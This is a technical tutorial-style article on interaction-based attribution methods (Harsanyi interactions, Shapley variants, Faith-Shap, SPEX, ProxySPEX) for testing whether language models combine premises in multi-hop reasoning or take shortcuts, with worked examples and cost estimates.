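# Using token interaction analysis to test multi-step reasoning and shortcut reliance in large language models

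## Multi-step reasoning, shortcuts and joint effects

Token interaction analysis identifies which parts of a prompt a language model uses together when it answers a question. An experimenter removes different combinations of parts from the prompt, records how strongly the model favours one fixed answer each time, and calculates how much of that preference appears only when certain parts are present together. The method is most interesting for questions that need several facts, because a model can often answer them correctly without combining the facts.

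A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). These probabilities can be used to answer questions. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". "Charles" should then be a likely next token, and "Darwin" should be likely once "Charles" is added to the text. Interaction analysis uses these probabilities, which can change considerably while the visible answer stays the same.

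### Two facts and a bridge

Answering a multi-hop question requires combining two or more facts, each called a "hop". Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The prompt supplies neither of the facts needed to complete it, so the model has to draw on its training for both that Stevie Wonder sang the song and who his mother was. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the unnamed intermediate answer that links the two facts. Other questions come with the facts attached, often in separate passages. *MuSiQue* (2021) describes one way to construct such questions, by joining two single-hop questions only if the answer to one is a named entity that the other mentions.

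A model may write out its reasoning steps before it answers, which is known as chain-of-thought, or it may answer straight away. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, calls the first explicit reasoning and the second implicit reasoning.

A model may answer a multi-step question by taking a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the answer without the reasoning the question should require. Often the shortcut is a direct association between the subject of the question and its answer, which skips the bridge entity. Surface patterns can also act as shortcuts. Pan and colleagues review work on arithmetic in which models often treated operations as if their order made no difference. This worked on problems with a fixed template but failed when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

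The passages can also offer a shortcut. HotpotQA, a widely used set of multi-hop questions, pairs each question with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two that should be needed to answer it and eight distractors. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects. The intended route runs from the reserve to the bonobo in one paragraph, and from the bonobo to "pygmy chimpanzee" in another. But *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace et al., 2019) points out that only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer there and ignore the reserve.

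To see how common this was, Min and colleagues trained a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine two. It scored 67 F1, about level with the best systems of early 2019. (F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, here out of 100.) Graduate students who were missing one of the two needed paragraphs scored 82 F1 on questions with a bridge entity, while others who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87. Min and colleagues also sorted 100 such questions by hand and judged that only 27 required both hops. The 2019 systems are out of date, but the finding is about the questions, so it applies to any model scored on them in this form.

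### What a right answer leaves open

Accuracy therefore does not separate reasoning from shortcuts. One way to tell them apart is to ask the sub-questions separately. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, found that several leading systems failed a large portion of the sub-questions even where they had answered the full question correctly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) uses this pattern to define a shortcut, and its experiments suggest that direct recall of the answer matters more for weaker models and harder queries.

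The definition is probably too simple. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave the open model Gemma-3-27B two-hop questions together with the two documents that hold the facts, sometimes in different languages. When the questions were in Chinese and the documents in other languages, the model got the sub-question about the bridge entity wrong in 33% of the cases where its final answer was correct, compared with 7% when everything was in English. A shortcut through one document is an unlikely explanation, because Meng and colleagues had already removed every question that their models could answer with a required document missing. When they added distractors on topics close to the bridging document, scores fell in the cases where the model had answered the full question correctly but the sub-question wrongly. The model apparently used the bridging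 document without being able to name the bridge entity when asked, so a failed sub-question is rather weak evidence of a shortcut.

Another approach is to make shortcuts impossible. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts that no earlier text could have linked. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was invented and the other real. Success under these conditions is good evidence of composition, but it does not show how a model answers ordinary questions about real people and places, where shortcuts are still available.

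Researchers can also look for multi-step reasoning inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They traced a path through its internal units from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the units for Texas and activated those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut alongside the two-step path, and the answer drew on both. Whether a model reasoned or took a shortcut may therefore have no yes-or-no answer, and a useful test has to measure how much each contributed. The tracing is laborious, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

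### Masking, the value function and log-odds

In interaction analysis, the experimenter changes only the input and reads the output, so the method does not require access to the model's internals. The experimenter first divides the prompt into features, the units to keep or remove. A feature can be as small as a token or as large as a passage. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) used single words for film reviews and whole sentences for HotpotQA.

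Masking a feature means removing it or putting a neutral stand-in in its place. Kang and colleagues illustrate it by replacing a word with a blank marker. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, instead replaced the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with a neutral baseline. (This variant does need access to the model's input layer.)

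The experimenter then needs a single number for the model's output on each masked prompt. The rule that produces this number is the value function. Lou and colleagues used the log-odds of the next token: if the model gives the chosen answer probability *p*, the value is

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

A probability of one half gives 0, about 0.95 gives 3, and about 0.02 gives −4. The chosen answer stays fixed, even where a masked prompt would lead the model to produce a different one. For answers longer than one token, Kang and colleagues based the score on the probability the model assigned to its whole original answer.

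Log-odds have two advantages over probability. First, they keep differences visible near certainty. A rise in probability of only 0.04, from 0.95 to 0.99, increases the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Second, independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their effects add on the logarithmic scale. If the effects of two premises do not add on that scale, the model is not combining them as independent evidence.

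### Two premises, four prompts

Suppose a prompt asks in which country a festival takes place and offers two premises:

- A: "The festival is held in Lund."
- B: "Lund is in Sweden."

The experimenter runs the model four times, with neither premise, with only A, with only B and with both, and records the log-odds of "Sweden". The table gives invented results for three models. All three assign "Sweden" a probability of about 95% with the full prompt, so they would score the same on an accuracy test.

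| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Joint effect | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: combines A and B | −4 | −3.5 | −3 | 3 | 5.5 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| Model 2: relies on B | −4 | −3.8 | 2.8 | 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Model 3: adds A and B separately | −4 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 3 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.75 |

In model 1, premise A alone raises the log-odds by 0.5 and premise B alone raises them by 1. If these effects simply added, both premises together would raise the log-odds by 1.5, from −4 to −2.5. With both premises, the log-odds are actually 3. The difference of 5.5 is the joint effect, the part of the score that appears only when A and B are both present. It can also be calculated directly from the four runs: 3 − (−3.5) − (−3) + (−4) = 5.5. Larger sets of features need a longer sum of the same kind.

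In model 2, premise B alone raises the log-odds from −4 to 2.8. Adding A raises them by another 0.2, the same amount A adds by itself, so the joint effect is 0. This is a small example of the bonobo problem. B mentions the only country in the prompt, so a model that names whatever country it finds will answer correctly without connecting the festival to Lund.

Many explanation methods give each feature a single attribution score, and the best known of these is the Shapley value. With two premises, a premise's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. In model 1, A adds 0.5 when it comes first and 6 when it comes after B, which averages to 3.25. B adds 1 when it comes first and 6.5 when it comes after A, which averages to 3.75. Each premise's score therefore includes half of the joint effect of 5.5.

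In model 3, A always adds 3.25 and B always adds 3.75, whether or not the other is present, yet the Shapley values are identical to those of model 1. Someone who saw only these values could not tell a model that needs both premises together from one that uses each as a separate hint. The values can still help find shortcuts, as in model 2, where B gets nearly all the credit.

The same problem occurs in real sentences. Kang and colleagues point out that in "Her acting never fails to impress", the praise depends on "never" and "fails" together, but single-feature methods assign positive sentiment to each word separately. The problem also limits what Meng and colleagues could conclude from a further analysis. They removed tokens one at a time and found that the bridging document accounted for at least a third of the total attribution, which is evidence that the document mattered, but not that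 the model combined it with the other document.

Scoring answers as right or wrong would not fix this. Model 3 gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.32 with A and 0.44 with B. If another answer is more probable in both cases, the model answers incorrectly with no premise or only one, and correctly with both. Model 1 produces the same pattern, so the four runs distinguish the two models only if the experimenter keeps the underlying numbers.

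The sign of the joint effect matters as well. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, deleted the two supporting passages of 51 HotpotQA questions, singly and together. Deleting one passage or the other lowered F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.205 and 0.186, and deleting both lowered it by 0.493. Jain and Vedam take the large joint loss as a sign of joint dependence. The effects are indeed not additive, but the four-run sum comes to 0.205 + 0.186 − 0.493, or about −0.10. A negative value means that each passage partly stands in for the other: with one still there, losing the other costs less. Premises that are useless apart would give a positive value. (The figure is an average, and individual questions may well go both ways.)

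Some measures drop the sign. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) computed the same four-run difference for pairs of tokens in two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, but kept only its size. Size was enough for relating the strength of interactions to syntax and idiom, but in a test of reasoning it would not distinguish interchangeable passages from mutually dependent premises.

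### The test

If a model reasons from its premises, the premises needed for the answer should have a joint effect on it, and irrelevant cues should have little effect. In the Lund prompt, the joint effect should be clearly positive, and masking a sentence about the festival's Norwegian sponsor should barely change the log-odds of "Sweden". These results would be evidence that the model combines the premises, but would not prove that it makes the intended inference.

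The run with neither premise checks for memorization. If the festival were famous and "Sweden" already scored 2 without any premises, the model would hardly need them, and a small joint effect would show only that it had memorized the answer. Lou and colleagues base their method on comparing results with and without a premise. One of their prompts states that Caren works at a school as a teacher, adds that Emily is Caren's colleague, and leaves the model to fill in Emily's job. They attribute the score without the statement about Caren to memory, and look for reasoning in what changes when the statement is added. They also report that many of the interactions behind reasonable-looking answers were incorrect, so such answers are worth examining too.

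Researchers have applied tests of this kind to models whose rules or shortcuts they knew in advance, to questions about several passages, and to short prompts made of logical premises, arithmetic or legal facts. Others have applied them to demonstrations, which are solved examples placed before a question, and to chain-of-thought, where the features are the steps the model wrote.

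## How interactions between parts of a prompt are defined and computed

The joint effect in the Lund example is a Harsanyi interaction between two features, but the same definition works for any number of features. The interaction is named after the economist John Harsanyi, who used it to study bargaining in groups. Mathematicians call the calculation the Möbius transform.

### The Harsanyi interaction

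Let *v*(*T*) be the value function when the prompt contains only the features in the set *T*, and let |*T*| be the number of features in that set. The Harsanyi interaction of a set *S* is

*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) · *v*(*T*), summed over every subset *T* of *S*.

The subsets include *S* itself and the empty set ∅, which stands for the prompt with every feature masked. A subset counts positively if it lacks an even number of the members of *S*, and negatively if it lacks an odd number. For three premises the sum has eight terms:

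*I*(ABC) = *v*(ABC) − *v*(AB) − *v*(AC) − *v*(BC) + *v*(A) + *v*(B) + *v*(C) − *v*(∅).

The subtractions take away whatever the pairs and single premises contribute, and what remains is the part of the score that needs all three.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give this formula together with its most useful property, which is that the interactions add back up to the output. For any masked prompt,

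*v*(*S*) = Σ *I*(*T*), summed over every subset *T* of *S*.

Model 1 from the Lund table is a small example. Its interactions are −4 for the empty set, 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 5.5 for the pair. They sum to 3, the log-odds with both premises. With only A in the prompt, the sum is −4 + 0.5 = −3.5, which also matches the table. Substituting the first formula into the second shows why the sum always equals the model's output. Every output for a set smaller than *S* appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so only *v*(*S*) remains.

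The match is exact for any list of outputs, even random numbers, so it is not by itself evidence of how a model works. Long alternating sums are also sensitive to small irregularities in the outputs. If each output had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error's standard deviation would be 0.2 for an interaction of two features and 3.2 for an interaction of ten, about as large as the effects in the Lund example. Kang and colleagues cite this amplification as a reason to search for interactions in a different mathematical form and then convert them to Harsanyi interactions.

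### AND and OR interactions

A Harsanyi interaction works like a logical AND, counting only when every member of the set is present, so it describes repetition awkwardly. Suppose a prompt names the festival's country in two sentences, and either sentence, or both together, raises the log-odds by 6. The Harsanyi interactions are then 6 for each sentence and −6 for the pair. With three such sentences, there are seven nonzero interactions (6 for each sentence, −6 for each pair and 6 for all three), although the model follows one simple rule.

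An OR interaction expresses the rule directly, as one effect of 6 that appears when any of the sentences is present. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), a study of legal judgments by language models, combines the two kinds. It splits the value function into two parts, *v*_and and *v*_or, which must add up to *v* for every masked prompt. The AND interactions come from applying the Harsanyi formula to the first part. The OR interactions come from a mirror image of it:

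*I*_or(*S*) = −Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) · *v*_or(*N* without *T*), summed over every subset *T* of *S*,

where *N* is the full set of features. The AND formula adds features to an empty prompt, while the OR formula removes them from a full one. If the whole value function goes into the OR part in the two-sentence example, the pair gets −(6 − 6 − 6 + 0) = 6 and each single sentence gets 0.

Every possible split reproduces the outputs exactly, so the experimenter needs another reason to prefer one. The legal study prefers the split with the smallest total interaction strength. For each masked prompt it sets

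*v*_and(*T*) = ½ *v*(*T*) + γ(*T*) and *v*_or(*T*) = ½ *v*(*T*) − γ(*T*),

and then adjusts all the γ values to minimise the sum of the absolute sizes of all AND and OR interactions. A penalty on absolute size tends to push many values to zero, so the outcome is usually a short list, and the last step drops whatever falls below a small threshold. In the two-sentence example, the total is 18 if everything goes into the AND part, 12 with an even split and 6 if everything goes into the OR part. No split can do better than 6, because the interactions have to add up to a change of 6.

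*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses the same decomposition, so the method is still in use. The method's drawback is that the labels partly reflect a preference for short lists. An AND interaction from such a fit is also a different quantity from the Harsanyi interaction of the undivided value function, and the two can differ in size for the same model and prompt.

The length of the shortened list has to be determined empirically. The legal study cites theoretical work in which the number of sizeable interactions among *n* features grows roughly as *n*^*p*, with *p* usually between 1.5 and 2. Ignoring constant factors, ten phrases would have about 30 to 100 sizeable interactions out of 1,024 possible sets.

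### How the indices share out a higher-order effect

Even a shortened list can be hard to read, so many researchers report interactions only up to a chosen order, such as single features and pairs. The effects of larger sets must then be divided among smaller ones, and *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the common methods differ in how they do this.

An idealised three-hop question shows how the measures differ. Suppose the output *v* is 6 when premises A, B and C are all present and 0 for the other seven subsets. The Harsanyi interaction is then 6 for the full set and 0 for every other set. The Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the premises that produce it, so each premise gets 2.

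The Shapley interaction index takes the four-run difference for a pair and averages it over the possible contexts, meaning the other features that might be present. For A and B there are two contexts here. Without C the difference is 0. With C it is *v*(ABC) − *v*(AC) − *v*(BC) + *v*(C) = 6. The average is 3. In general, with |*T*| at least |*S*|, the index works out as

Σ *I*(*T*) / (|*T*| − |*S*| + 1), summed over every set *T* that contains *S*.

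A pair therefore gets 6/2 = 3 and a single premise gets 6/3 = 2. These scores are not shares of the 6, since the three single scores already add up to 6 and the three pairs bring the total to 15.

Shapley-Taylor scores do add up to the total change. Below the chosen order *k*, each set keeps its Harsanyi interaction. Sets of exactly *k* features also receive an equal share of every larger interaction that contains them. A triple contains three pairs, so at order 2 each pair gets 6/3 = 2 and each single premise gets 0. For any set *S* of size *k*, the formula is

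Σ *I*(*T*) / C(|*T*|, *k*), summed over every set *T* that contains *S*,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

Faith-Shap starts from prediction. It asks which scores for sets of up to ℓ features best reproduce the outputs on all masked prompts when one simply adds up the scores of the sets that are present. "Best" means the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. A prompt with *s* of the *n* features has a weight proportional to

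(*n* − 1) / (C(*n*, *s*) · *s* · (*n* − *s*)),

and the fit must be exact for the empty and the full prompt. Tsai and colleagues derive the solution. For a set *S* of *s* features, it is *I*(*S*) plus a correction,

(−1)^(ℓ − *s*) · *s*/(ℓ + *s*) · C(ℓ, *s*) · Σ [C(*t* − 1, ℓ) / C(*t* + ℓ − 1, ℓ + *s*)] · *I*(*T*),

where the sum runs over the sets *T* that contain *S* and have *t* > ℓ features. At order 2, a pair in the three-premise case gets 2/4 · 1 · 1 · 6 = 3. A single premise gets −(1/3) · 2 · (1/4) · 6 = −1.

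| Method | Each premise | Each pair | Triple | Sum of scores | Surrogate fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value | 2 | none | none | 6 | −0.90 |
| Shapley interaction index, up to order 2 | 2 | 3 | none | 15 | not meant to be added |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 2 | none | 6 | 0.62 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1 | 3 | none | 6 | 0.81 |

The last column gives the surrogate fit, which measures how well the scores predict the outputs on masked prompts:

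R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the outputs from their mean).

A value of 1 means a perfect match, and a negative value means a worse match than always guessing the mean. Many papers call this measure faithfulness. The table weights all eight prompts equally.

The −1 in the last row arises because Faith-Shap at order 2 has no term for the triple and approximates its effect with the terms for single premises and pairs. It does not mean that a premise counts against the answer. Faith-Shap predicts −1 for a single premise and −1 − 1 + 3 = 1 for a pair, although the true value is 0 in both cases. Its prediction for the full prompt is correct. Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts 0 for a single premise but predicts 2 for a pair.

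Scores that stop at order 2 can fail to show whether a model needs all three premises in a three-hop test. A second model might gain 2 from each pair of premises and nothing further from the triple. Its order-2 Shapley-Taylor scores are again 0 for each premise and 2 for each pair, so they cannot distinguish it from one that needs all three. The order should therefore be at least the number of premises the reasoning is supposed to combine.

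Computing interactions only up to a low order can reverse the sign of a score. Tsai and colleagues give an example with eleven people working on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A larger group produces one unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair of members, because some pairs do not cooperate. Order-2 Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a score of +0.1, which suggests mutual benefit, while Faith-Shap gives −0.091, close to the actual penalty. If the penalty is 0.2, the full group produces 0 and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0, but Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.191 per pair. This is a strong argument for using Faith-Shap or the full Harsanyi list in tests that rely on the sign to distinguish complementary premises from redundant ones.

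### The cost of exact values

Each feature is either present or masked, so *n* features give 2^*n* different prompts, and computing exact interaction values requires the model's output on all of them. Ten features take 1,024 runs, twenty take about a million, and a hundred would take about 10^30.

Evaluating every combination of features is feasible for short prompts. The free Python package *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) computes 18 indices and related quantities exactly from a complete table of outputs, including all those compared above. It also contains 2,042 precomputed benchmark cases with known answers for testing approximation methods. For cases with up to 16 features, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues evaluated every combination, which took at most 65,536 evaluations per case.

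The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use larger features, as *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) recommends. A prompt of 300 words might have only ten sentences, but treating each sentence as one feature hides the effects inside it. The same paper mentions an algorithm that finds *K* sizeable Harsanyi interactions among *n* features with computation proportional to *nK* log *n*, provided that all the others are negligible. However, Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm of this type fails in practice because of the noise amplification described above.

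Limiting the order can still leave too many sets to fit a score to each. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs but about 75 million sets of five. SPEX and ProxySPEX both avoid this problem by finding the few important sets without listing the rest.

### SPEX: masks built from an error-correcting code

SPEX begins by rewriting the value function in Fourier form. Each set of features *k* has a coefficient *F*(*k*), and its contribution to the output is either +*F*(*k*) or −*F*(*k*), depending on whether the prompt contains an even or an odd number of the features in *k*. The output is the sum of all these contributions:

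*v*(*T*) = Σ (−1)^(number of features in both *T* and *k*) · *F*(*k*), summed over every set *k*.

This is another exact way to write the same outputs, and it treats noise much better, since small errors in the outputs stay small in the coefficients. A short formula leads back to the Harsanyi interactions:

*I*(*S*) = (−2)^|*S*| · Σ *F*(*k*), summed over every set *k* that contains *S*.

The Harsanyi and Fourier forms can look very different. The three-premise case has a single Harsanyi interaction of 6, but all eight Fourier coefficients have the same size, 0.75. The coefficients for single premises and the triple are negative, and the rest are positive. The conversion gives −8 · (−0.75) = 6 for the triple, and the coefficients cancel to 0 for every smaller set.

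Kang and colleagues designed the masks so that large coefficients can be detected. The procedure first draws a random pattern that generates 2^*b* masks, or 256 at their usual setting of *b* = 8. A small Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, each the sum of a large group of the original coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many of the groups will contain just one of them. The group's sum then gives that coefficient's approximate size, but doesn't show which set of features it belongs to.

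To identify the set, SPEX runs the same 256 masks again with some features flipped between present and masked. The contribution of *k* changes sign if the flip includes an odd number of the features in *k*, and otherwise stays the same. If *k* is the pair A and B, flipping A alone changes the sign, but flipping both does not. Flipping each of 100 features in turn would reveal the members of *k* directly, but would take 100 repetitions. SPEX reduces this to 40 by choosing the flips according to a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code.

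Such a code adds check bits to a message so that a receiver can repair errors. Here the message is the list of features in *k*, written as 100 zeros and ones, and the 40 sign changes are its check bits. The experimenter knows the check bits, apart from some noise, and does not know the message. SPEX fills in the message with zeros and lets the decoder repair it. Every feature that belongs to *k* then looks like an error in the message. With a decoder that can repair five errors, the procedure succeeds as long as the number of features in *k* plus the number of misread signs is at most five. (A refinement that takes into account how clear each sign was can recover some sets beyond that limit.)

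SPEX uses three random patterns, each of which groups the coefficients differently. When it decodes a set in one group, it subtracts that set's coefficient from the other groups that contain it. A group that held two large coefficients may then hold only one, so SPEX can decode it too. It repeats this until it finds no new sets. The resulting list of sets and coefficients is enough to calculate any of the indices above without running the model again.

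For 100 features, three patterns of 256 masks each, with 41 versions of each mask (the original and 40 flips), require 31,488 model calls. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 20,000. The number depends heavily on *b*, and with *b* = 6 it would be only 7,872, at some loss of accuracy. Prompt length matters much less, since about 1,000 features need 43,008 calls at *b* = 8.

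The resulting fit varies widely between tasks. On film reviews, with a small classifier called DistilBERT, Kang and colleagues report an average R² that falls from 1.00 for reviews of 8 to 15 words to 0.71 for those of more than 1,000 words. The R² of LIME, a popular method that scores features one at a time, falls from 0.83 to 0.59. Shapley values are far worse predictors, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews, the same weakness seen in the −0.90 in the table above. On DROP, a set of questions that involve counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, SPEX had an R² of 0.48 to 0.67 for answers from a small Llama model. That was better than LIME, but a third to a half of the variation remained unexplained, and the search may have missed interactions that are not on its list.

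Short prompts do not need this method. When all sets of up to a few features can be listed, Kang and colleagues suggest fitting the sets' Fourier coefficients directly, with a penalty that favours few nonzero coefficients.

### ProxySPEX: random masks and boosted trees

Making tens of thousands of calls per prompt takes a lot of compute with a large model. ProxySPEX fits equally well with roughly a tenth as many calls, or about 2,000 for 100 features. It trains a low-compute stand-in for the language model and then analyses the stand-in.

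The method first runs the language model on randomly masked prompts, where each combination of features is equally likely. It then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the language model's outputs from the masks. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether sentence 4 is present, and gives a number at the end of each path. Boosting adds up the outputs of many such trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it.

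The third step extracts Fourier coefficients exactly from the trees, without further calls to the language model. The calculation works upwards from the end of each path. At a question about feature *i*, it combines the coefficients from the branch where *i* is masked with those from the branch where *i* is present. For each set of features, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients becomes the new coefficient for that set, and half their difference becomes the coefficient for that set with *i* added.

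A tree for the three-premise case would split on A, then B, then C, and output 6 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. At the split on C, the branches hold 0 and 6, which gives coefficients of 3 for the empty set and −3 for C. The split on B turns these into four coefficients of size 1.5, and the split on A turns those into eight of size 0.75, the same values as before. ProxySPEX then keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in the tests by Butler and colleagues. ProxySPEX can then re-estimate these coefficients from the original outputs, though this step is optional.

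Trees suit this job because when a set of features has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets with one feature fewer usually do too. Butler and colleagues found this pattern by applying SPEX to 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until R² exceeded 0.9, then ranking the coefficients by size. For sets near the top, on average more than 80% of these smaller subsets were also near the top. A tree can therefore find a large interaction one feature at a time, since each step already improves the prediction.

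This finding concerns Fourier coefficients, and a pure three-way AND satisfies it perfectly. All eight of its coefficients have the same magnitude, although no single premise or pair of premises has any effect without the rest. A high share is therefore no reason to think that a model first responds to each premise separately and then adds something for the combination.

ProxySPEX has trouble when a large Fourier coefficient stands alone. This would happen if each additional negation in a prompt flipped the response. Removing any single negation would then reverse the output, and splitting on just one of them would give a tree no average benefit. Butler and colleagues found that the trees did poorly on artificial functions built from ten isolated sets of five features. They measured the regularity only on reviews and captions, so a researcher who uses ProxySPEX on logical puzzles should check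 the R² on fresh masks before interpreting the list.

### Estimators from 2026

The trees only approximate the language model, and in ProxySPEX any error in the approximation carries over into the interactions. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which adds a correction for this error. The interaction indices it estimates are linear, so an index's value for the language model equals its value for the trees plus its value for the difference between the model and the trees. ProxySHAP calculates the value for the trees exactly and estimates the value for the difference from the prompts it has already run.

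ProxySHAP also calculates the chosen index directly from the trees, without Fourier coefficients. Its computation for each interaction is proportional to the size of the trees, while computation through Fourier coefficients can grow as 4^*d* for trees of depth *d*. ProxySPEX therefore has to drop some coefficients, which reduces its accuracy. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, the previous best method with few model calls, and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method that was the previous best with many.

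The correction is not always worth making. Thies and colleagues prove that its random error can grow as *n*^(*k* − 1) divided by the number of masked prompts, where *k* is the order of the interaction. They advise using it with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of prompts is much larger than *n*^(*k* − 1). For three-way interactions among 100 sentences, *n*^(*k* − 1) is 10,000, so with 2,000 calls, using the trees alone is better.

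Two other recent papers are less directly useful for testing reasoning. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses ProxySPEX to choose Fourier terms for an estimator called OddSHAP, which had the best average rank of the eleven methods in its comparison. OddSHAP estimates only single-feature Shapley values, but the theory behind it is relevant. Shapley values depend only on the Fourier coefficients of sets with an odd number of features, so the coefficients for pairs do not affect them. This is another way to see why Shapley values cannot separate models 1 and 3 in the Lund example. *TT-FSI* (2026) treats Faith-Shap as a Möbius transform followed by a correction, and makes the arithmetic on the outputs more efficient by carrying out both steps with tensor-trains, a compressed format for very large tables.

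### Access to probabilities

All these methods need the probability of the fixed answer on every masked prompt. If a model's weights are downloadable, the experimenter can always get this by supplying the answer text and reading off the probability of each token.

With a closed model, the experimenter can use only the outputs that the provider returns. Kang and colleagues ran SPEX on one such model, the July 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They instructed the model to answer only "True" or "False" and used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" as the value function. This works if the provider returns log-probabilities for both words, even when one is unlikely. Longer answers are harder to analyze because the experimenter needs the probability of a specified text, not just of the text the model produces. Providers decide separately for each model which probabilities to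 return, so the same analysis may not be possible on GPT-4o mini's successors.

If a provider returns only text, one can estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this is expensive and imprecise. Taking 100 samples for each of 2,000 masked prompts would require 200,000 calls. That many samples per prompt would barely distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.999, although their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9.

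Even with full access, studies use different value functions. For an answer of several tokens, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* adds up the log-odds of each token. If an answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the sum is 4.4, while the log-odds of the whole answer (probability 0.81) are 1.45. Interaction sizes are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same value function.

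## What a joint effect proves about reasoning, and what it does not

A joint effect is measured from a model's outputs and doesn't by itself show that the model reasoned in multiple steps. A model can produce a large joint effect without working through any steps, and the absence of a joint effect doesn't rule out that it worked through two.

### The case for interactions as inference patterns

The strongest case for the inference comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has written much of the literature on AND and OR interactions. The group regards each sizeable interaction as a pattern the model really uses, because the interactions reproduce the model's output on every masked prompt, only a few of them are large, and the same ones recur across inputs and models. If a short list of word combinations predicts how a model responds to a thousand versions of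 a prompt, and a separately trained model gives a similar list, the combinations are probably more than an artefact of the arithmetic.

The group has also raised the main doubt about this, which is that the scores may be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. Li and Zhang (2023) tested this possibility experimentally in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*

### Exact reproduction is an identity

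Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the Harsanyi formula and its inverse for any real-valued function of a set of features, so the formulas reproduce random numbers as exactly as they reproduce a model's outputs.

Every way of splitting the model's output into AND and OR parts matches that output exactly. Chen, Lou and colleagues therefore say in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (2024) that the match is "not the ultimate guarantee" that an explanation is faithful.

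Li and Zhang trained small networks on data in which they had assigned some of the labels at random. With more random labels, the networks' interactions recurred less from one input to the next, but they still added up exactly to the output. This exact match therefore cannot distinguish a network that has learned a task from one that has memorised noise. The evidence has to come from sparsity (how few interactions are large) and transfer (how often they recur across inputs).

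### When only a few interactions are large

Sparsity is a substantive finding, since most functions of ten features do not reduce to a few dozen terms. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that it follows from three conditions. Let *ū*(*m*) be the average of *v*(*T*) − *v*(∅) over all sets *T* of *m* features, which is how much the score rises on average when *m* features are visible. The conditions are:

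- **Limited order.** Interactions of more than *M* features are zero.
- **Monotonicity.** The average *ū*(*m*) never falls as *m* grows.
- **Gradual decline.** For any *m*′ ≤ *m*, *ū*(*m*′) is at least (*m*′/*m*)^*p* · *ū*(*m*), for some positive constant *p*. Masking features may lower the average score only at a polynomial rate.

Under these conditions, the number of interactions of order *k* with a size of at least τ grows no faster than about

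*n*^(*p* + δ) / (τ · |η|),

where δ is a correction term and η is the fraction of the order-*k* effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. Unless the cancellation is almost complete, this is usually far below the number of possible sets.

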